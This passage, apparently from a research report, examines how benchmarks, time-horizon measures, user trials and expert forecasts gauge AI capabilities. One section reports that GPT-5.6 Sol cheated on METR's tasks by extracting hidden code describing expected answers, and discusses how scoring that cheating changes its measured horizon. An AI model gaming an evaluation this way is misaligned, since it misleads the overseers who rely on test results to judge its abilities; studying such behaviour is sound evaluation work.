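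The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%, and the best model scored 5%.

Anyone who still relied on the 5% figure in 2026 would have badly underestimated the newest models. But 98% on these problems doesn't mean a model can do 98% of a mathematician's work. A mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking, whereas Epoch supplies these problems and someone already knows the answer to each.

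### A scale in hours

Percentages on different tests have no common unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to use human working time as a unit that people could easily understand. Skilled people are timed as they do a range of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then gives each model's time horizon, the measure described earlier, at success rates of 50% and 80%.

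The model attempts each task about eight times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The curve uses the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when success and failure are equally likely and fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, as listed in Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to draw the whole curve. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 at 27 minutes and zero at 289. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405, per doubling. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

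ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.405 × log₂(289/t)

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It is expected to fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks and still complete more than one in five that take a person a working week. A reader who hears "almost five hours" might instead assume that the model reliably does anything shorter and fails at anything longer.

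The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is only illustrative, because METR's tests can't measure the model's performance on seven-second tasks that precisely. But it shows how little a reader can infer from a 50% horizon about jobs that have to go right almost every time.

### What the hours hide

A horizon measures the length of a task by the time a person needs to complete it. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that people often misread it as the time the model works, which may be longer or much shorter.

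An extra hour or an extra doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the drop in Claude Opus 4.5's success rate, from 95% at 2 minutes to 80% at 27 minutes, is due in good part to the shape METR chose for the curve.

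The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, it had to estimate the horizons again. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but METR could redo the estimates for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available.

As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks they couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it often fails, and METR had few that were long enough. It considered measurements above about 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using by then.

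GPT-5.6 Sol then showed how much could depend on a marking rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
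| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so very little was left to determine the curve. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It partly relied on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, so the horizon contributed little to the judgement it was supposed to inform.

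Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work it was given. But a model that breaks into the marking system has shown a skill, and a reader concerned about loss of control might care more about that skill than about how the model did on the task.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models kept improving on tasks that a program can mark. But when models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

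Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the published time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own work, where he finds that models manage much shorter tasks. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. His comparison isn't entirely reliable either, since staff decide which jobs to give a model and may give it harder ones as it improves. Still, it is a reason not to read a horizon of "five hours" as five hours of ordinary work.

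### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of logical reasoning has poor construct validity if a model can fail it for lack of legal knowledge, or pass it by remembering the answers. A large review cited by Margondai and colleagues found that nearly all the benchmarks it examined either defined their subject poorly or used tasks that didn't represent it well.

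Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it when she returns might rate 4 for social understanding but 0 for reasoning about quantities.

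GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions. Many benchmarks measured something other than what their designers claimed. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also relied heavily on several other abilities. In three tests of reasoning about time, the questions were so similar in difficulty that the tests could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

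The researchers then used the ratings to define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR does with hours. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but if the researchers had repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times in the test, that percentage would have fallen below 40%. The 4.3 would have stayed the same, because it depends on how the model performs at each level of demand rather than on how many questions the test has at each level.

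This helps settle arguments between people who quote different scores. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same work, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. Someone who has seen only one of these scores will overrate the model if it was the first and underrate it if it was the second.

Researchers can also use the profiles to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. If a question requires level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however strong it is on other scales. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions for 15 models and measured how well it separated successes from failures. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a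 randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does using the model's average score, because that predicts the same chance of success for every question.

The program reached 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it hadn't seen, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it hadn't seen. These results are well above what an average score can achieve, but the predictions are weakest on work unlike the existing tests, where users need them most. They also worsened most for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough for those models.

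Even this result is easy to misreport. Microsoft gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so someone who predicted success every time would have been 71% accurate but had an AUROC of only 0.5.

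## Does using a model teach people what it can do?

Using a model teaches people something about that model and the work they give it. But people use very different models for very different work, so what one person learns may not apply to another. Even experienced users can be wrong about whether a model is helping them, because they seldom see how the same task would have gone without it.

### Which model people meet

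In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that there was a growing gap in how people understand AI's abilities. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports his complaint that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. He also argued that recent gains are mostly in technical work, such as programming, maths and research. Someone who pays for the best model but uses it for search and advice may therefore notice little change.

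Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), gives two reasons why models do better at technical work. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks a program can grade, and businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which was failing simple questions in Instagram clips, with its best coding agent, which could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it work through many steps with little supervision. People who had seen only the clips and people who had used only the agent could disagree about AI even if both described what they saw accurately.

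Willison points out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When he wrote, its stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o, though models can be wrong about their own training. Many users would assume that the version they can talk to is the most advanced, and few would think to check.

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly 6%. It had no figure for people who run coding agents, but called them "a fraction of that fraction". Agents are far more common among technical workers. In a METR (2026) survey conducted between February and April, half of the 349 respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR recruited many of them through GitHub and its staff's contacts,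 so the true share among technical workers may be lower.

Experience also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. These figures come from a company that sells AI models, but if they are roughly right, two OpenAI researchers who use the same agent every day for different kinds of work could form quite different views of it.

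### Reasons to doubt heavy users

Karpathy's argument suggests that people should listen to the heaviest users of the best models. But heavy users have put time and money into these tools, and many work for companies that sell them. Axios cites a finding by Anthropic that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may explain this, but people who get good results are also more likely to keep using a model. Anthropic also benefits if customers believe that practice improves results.

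Anthropic employees answering informal polls in October 2026 said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent more than two months examining the company's internal data, considered the polls very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

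The gap between 12 and two isn't all exaggeration, because one figure describes a person's work and the other a company's progress. If AI makes a share *s* of a project *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. If half the work goes 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Someone who spends the day on the faster half could easily overestimate the effect on the whole project.

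### A trial with 16 developers

Checking whether skilled users can judge their own gains requires measuring those gains independently. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR between February and June 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

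The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task. To measure the effect, Becker and colleagues divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it and subtracted 1, so a negative result meant that AI saved time.

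The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks really took, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once. If it takes two hours with AI, the developer doesn't find out that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without.

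The recordings showed that, when using AI, the developers spent less time coding and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and checking the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that using AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster, but the trial didn't test this explanation. Rush told IBM's Antonia Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study did not fully address why there was a perception gap.

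People can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which developers finished a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster with AI but estimated a gain of about 35%. The measured effects were far apart, but both groups believed AI had given them a moderate boost.

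Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% slowdown to other settings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that a model had little to add. The tools are also old now, so the figure doesn't show how current ones affect developers' speed.

### Why the second trial was hard to read

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that these ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

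METR did not trust even these figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers using agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken.

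Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the time across all ten. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, although someone who misjudges the average gain may still recognise the tasks where the gain is largest. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting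 to do without AI.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warned about posts that presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The posts left out METR's view that the data was unreliable, so they made the same error as people who still cite the 2025 slowdown as current.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot only compared the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

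### What users count as a gain

In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it without AI.

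METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

Users often notice a model's mistakes without rating its usefulness any lower. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers gave 67 usable answers about how they had lost time when using coding agents. Almost half described wrong or low-quality output. These engineers rated their productivity at 4.2, compared with 4.3 for the others, and both groups reported a median of nine hours saved in the past week. Self-reports can't show whether the mistakes wasted little time compared with the gains or whether people didn't subtract that time.

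Using a model can create extra work for people other than the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents both made developers more productive, but firms' output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed revision. A developer who feels faster may well be right but still overestimate the firm's gain, because a colleague does the extra checking.

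### Judging an answer by how it reads

Developers can at least run their code to check it, but people who ask a model about history or physics often have only its wording to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge answers from that wording. They gave 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

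The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model might give option C a probability of 0.46 and each of the others less. It would then answer C with a fluent explanation, and the user would not see the probability.

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If people give 20 answers an 80% chance of being right and 12 are right, the error is 20 percentage points. The average error across groups was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly too trusting.

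People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on AUROC, the measure described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

These results may exaggerate how much people overtrust a model in ordinary use. The questions were chosen to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who knew roughly how often a model is right on everyday questions would look too trusting here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap in AUROC, though, because people and models were judging the same answers.

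In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. With GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. Across all three models, people's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that chance could explain. People trusted answers that began with "I am not sure" much less than those that began with "I am sure".

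### Asking the model

Users can't usually see a model's token probabilities, but they can ask it how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how reliable the answers are. Models first estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

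The researchers then tested whether models learn from their results. In each of 512 runs of a game, a model was offered nine work contracts, one after another, and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, so accepting a contract was profitable on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose contracts that the model could complete half the time. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

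GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident throughout and earned almost nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at predicting which tasks it could do. All the models made reasonable decisions given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models did worse than they could have.

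Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates either. On 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark described earlier, the researchers asked the models for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

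Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances of success. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may judge themselves better. The study did not compare models with people, but in earlier work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, models predicted their own results about as well as people predicted theirs, or better.

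### What helps users judge better

Steyvers and colleagues tested a promising remedy, matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. They set two confidence thresholds. An answer would begin with "I am not sure" below the first, "I am somewhat sure" between the two, and "I am sure" above the second. They estimated the effect by reanalysing only the judgements from their second experiment where the wording happened to match. For all three models, people's confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

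But they did not answer more questions correctly themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so a warning gave them a reason to doubt the model's answer but did not help them find a better one. A warning would probably be more useful to a pharmacist with a reference book. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence also works only if that confidence is accurate, and further training can make it less accurate, as it did with GPT-4.

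Feedback can help when it is quick and clear. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, which gave participants this kind of feedback, more than half learned to divide the work correctly, and more did so with the "black box" presentation. By contrast, the developers in METR's study could see whether their code worked, but not how long the task would have taken under the other condition.

A developer could create that feedback by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then timing the task. But METR's first trial used 246 tasks, and its interval was still 37 percentage points wide. One developer with about 15 tasks would get an interval roughly four times as wide and learn almost nothing from it. A team that pooled its results would learn much more.

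The developers in METR's trial wrote down a forecast for every task and recorded how long it took, but at the end they still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time. A written forecast helps people check a belief only if they compare it with what happened.

Knowing about the problem may help too. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR thinks this is probably because they knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR also suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of relying on employees' own estimates. Managers may see more of the reviewing and repair work that falls on colleagues, though METR has not yet tested whether managers' estimates are more accurate.

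## How well have experts predicted what models would be able to do?

Experts badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2022, came close for 2025, and were too low again on at least one test for 2026. They have done worse at predicting effects outside benchmarks, where they have guessed both too high and too low. Forecasters can't try the models they judge, as users can, because nobody has built those models yet. But they write down numbers and dates, so anyone can check their predictions later.

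### A contest that began in 2021

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Such platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they believe. Under one such rule, a forecaster who gives a yes-or-no event probability p loses (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% then loses least on average by saying 70%.

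Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside the ranges the forecasters thought likely. They had expected models to pass 50% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic, but models reached that score three years earlier.

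The 50.3% score on MATH came from the model Minerva, whose results appeared on the last day that counted. The best score before then was about 7%, so if Minerva's results had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a sudden jump.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their estimates, which made some of them look more certain than they were. But this doesn't fully explain their error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

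Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU score was also well within the range he gave for it. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

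Steinhardt had listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and further training on maths, and most of them happened. But he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. His final figures were therefore better than his reasoning, and because they covered only two benchmarks, some of the success could be luck.

### Superforecasters and the maths Olympiad

In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, meaning generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

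Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In the same tournament, these people overestimated green technology, which is evidence against the explanation that they underestimate technology in general. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

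Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a formula, so this result doesn't show that the formula would have predicted the jump on MATH.

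### What would GPT-4 get wrong?

Gary Marcus, a scientist who has criticized relying on ever larger language models, published seven predictions about GPT-4 in *Communications of the ACM* around the end of 2022. He knew people who had tried the model, and he expected it to amaze the public but still have the faults of earlier models.

Several of his predictions held up. He expected GPT-4 to make foolish errors that would be hard to anticipate, and Zhou and colleagues later found almost no level of difficulty at which it was free of mistakes. He also expected it to keep inventing facts fluently, and OpenAI admitted this problem when it released the model.

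Marcus was less clearly right about medicine. He thought GPT-4 would not be reliable enough to give medical advice, but in the 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone did better at diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. A diagnosis test isn't the same as advising patients, though. Marcus had also predicted only that the model would "occasionally" give dangerous nonsense, which could mean once in a thousand answers or once in five.

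Marcus's other predictions are safe or still open. He said GPT-4 would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks, which hardly anyone would now dispute. He also said its output would be hard to connect reliably to other programs. Coding agents now routinely connect model output to other programs, but they run on later models. Finally, he predicted that trustworthy general AI would need built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning, as well as larger models. Developers have since added tools and written reasoning to language models, but they still build on the same kind of model, so both Marcus and his opponents can claim some support.

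People also made narrower predictions in online discussions in 2022. One person wrote that GPT-4 would be unable to multiply five-digit numbers and would get the middle digits wrong. GPT-4 did get the middle digits wrong in its answer to 6438 × 9038, described earlier, although those numbers have only four digits. Another person thought it more likely than not that GPT-4 wouldn't be able to reliably count how often a word appears in a sentence. GPT-4's accuracy on Ball and colleagues' lists of fruit varied widely with the layout of the prompt, so whether this prediction was right depends on the prompt and on what counts as reliable. Both predictions were more useful than a general warning about foolish errors, because an afternoon of testing could have refuted them.

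### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people.

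| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
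| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021. The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would invite scrutiny.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because the test was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, citing estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. But OpenAI's later audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. If no correct solution could pass those, even a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

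On questions that weren't about benchmarks, respondents expected about half the revenue that the companies reached and three times as much public concern as the polls found. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The two errors went in opposite directions, so raising every forecast to correct for the revenue error would have made the forecast of public concern worse.

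### AI 2027 and other early dates

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within three years. They later checked their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

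That figure depends on how the group combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The group averaged within each category and then across categories, so that computing power didn't dominate the result. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%.

The individual results vary even more. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, because the graph contained a mistake. Readers could therefore conclude that progress was slightly faster than predicted or much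 slower, depending on whether they relied on the underlying model or the graph.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, also found that some of the results the scenario predicted came late. At the start of October, for example, an AI system passed the computer-use score that the scenario had predicted for August.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030. These projections use one year of data and assume that if benchmark results are behind the scenario, progress on automating research is too.

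*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that general AI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It counts three as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

Companies have made similar predictions about their own products. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of that at around 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise definition and earlier milestones. Without earlier milestones, outsiders can check little before the deadline, and an imprecise definition may leave them disagreeing about whether the prediction came true.

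### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Because the experts were predicting the highest score, their median forecast for 2026 has already proved too low.

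The evidence of a leap in ability is weaker than it sounds. According to a reader's comment on that post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The four previous leaders had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the usual margin of error on 33% is about 24 percentage points either way. Testing each new model also creates another chance of a high score by luck.

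The panel also predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year remained.

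In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for five areas. In each area, it named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the predictions in August, with AI models doing much of the work.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
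| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
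| Maths | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had completed two to four, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. The author judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was well ahead of the predictions in maths, but only roughly on track in logistics. A program can check a maths proof, while organising a wedding involves months of dealing with caterers and guests.

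### Famous misses are a selected sample

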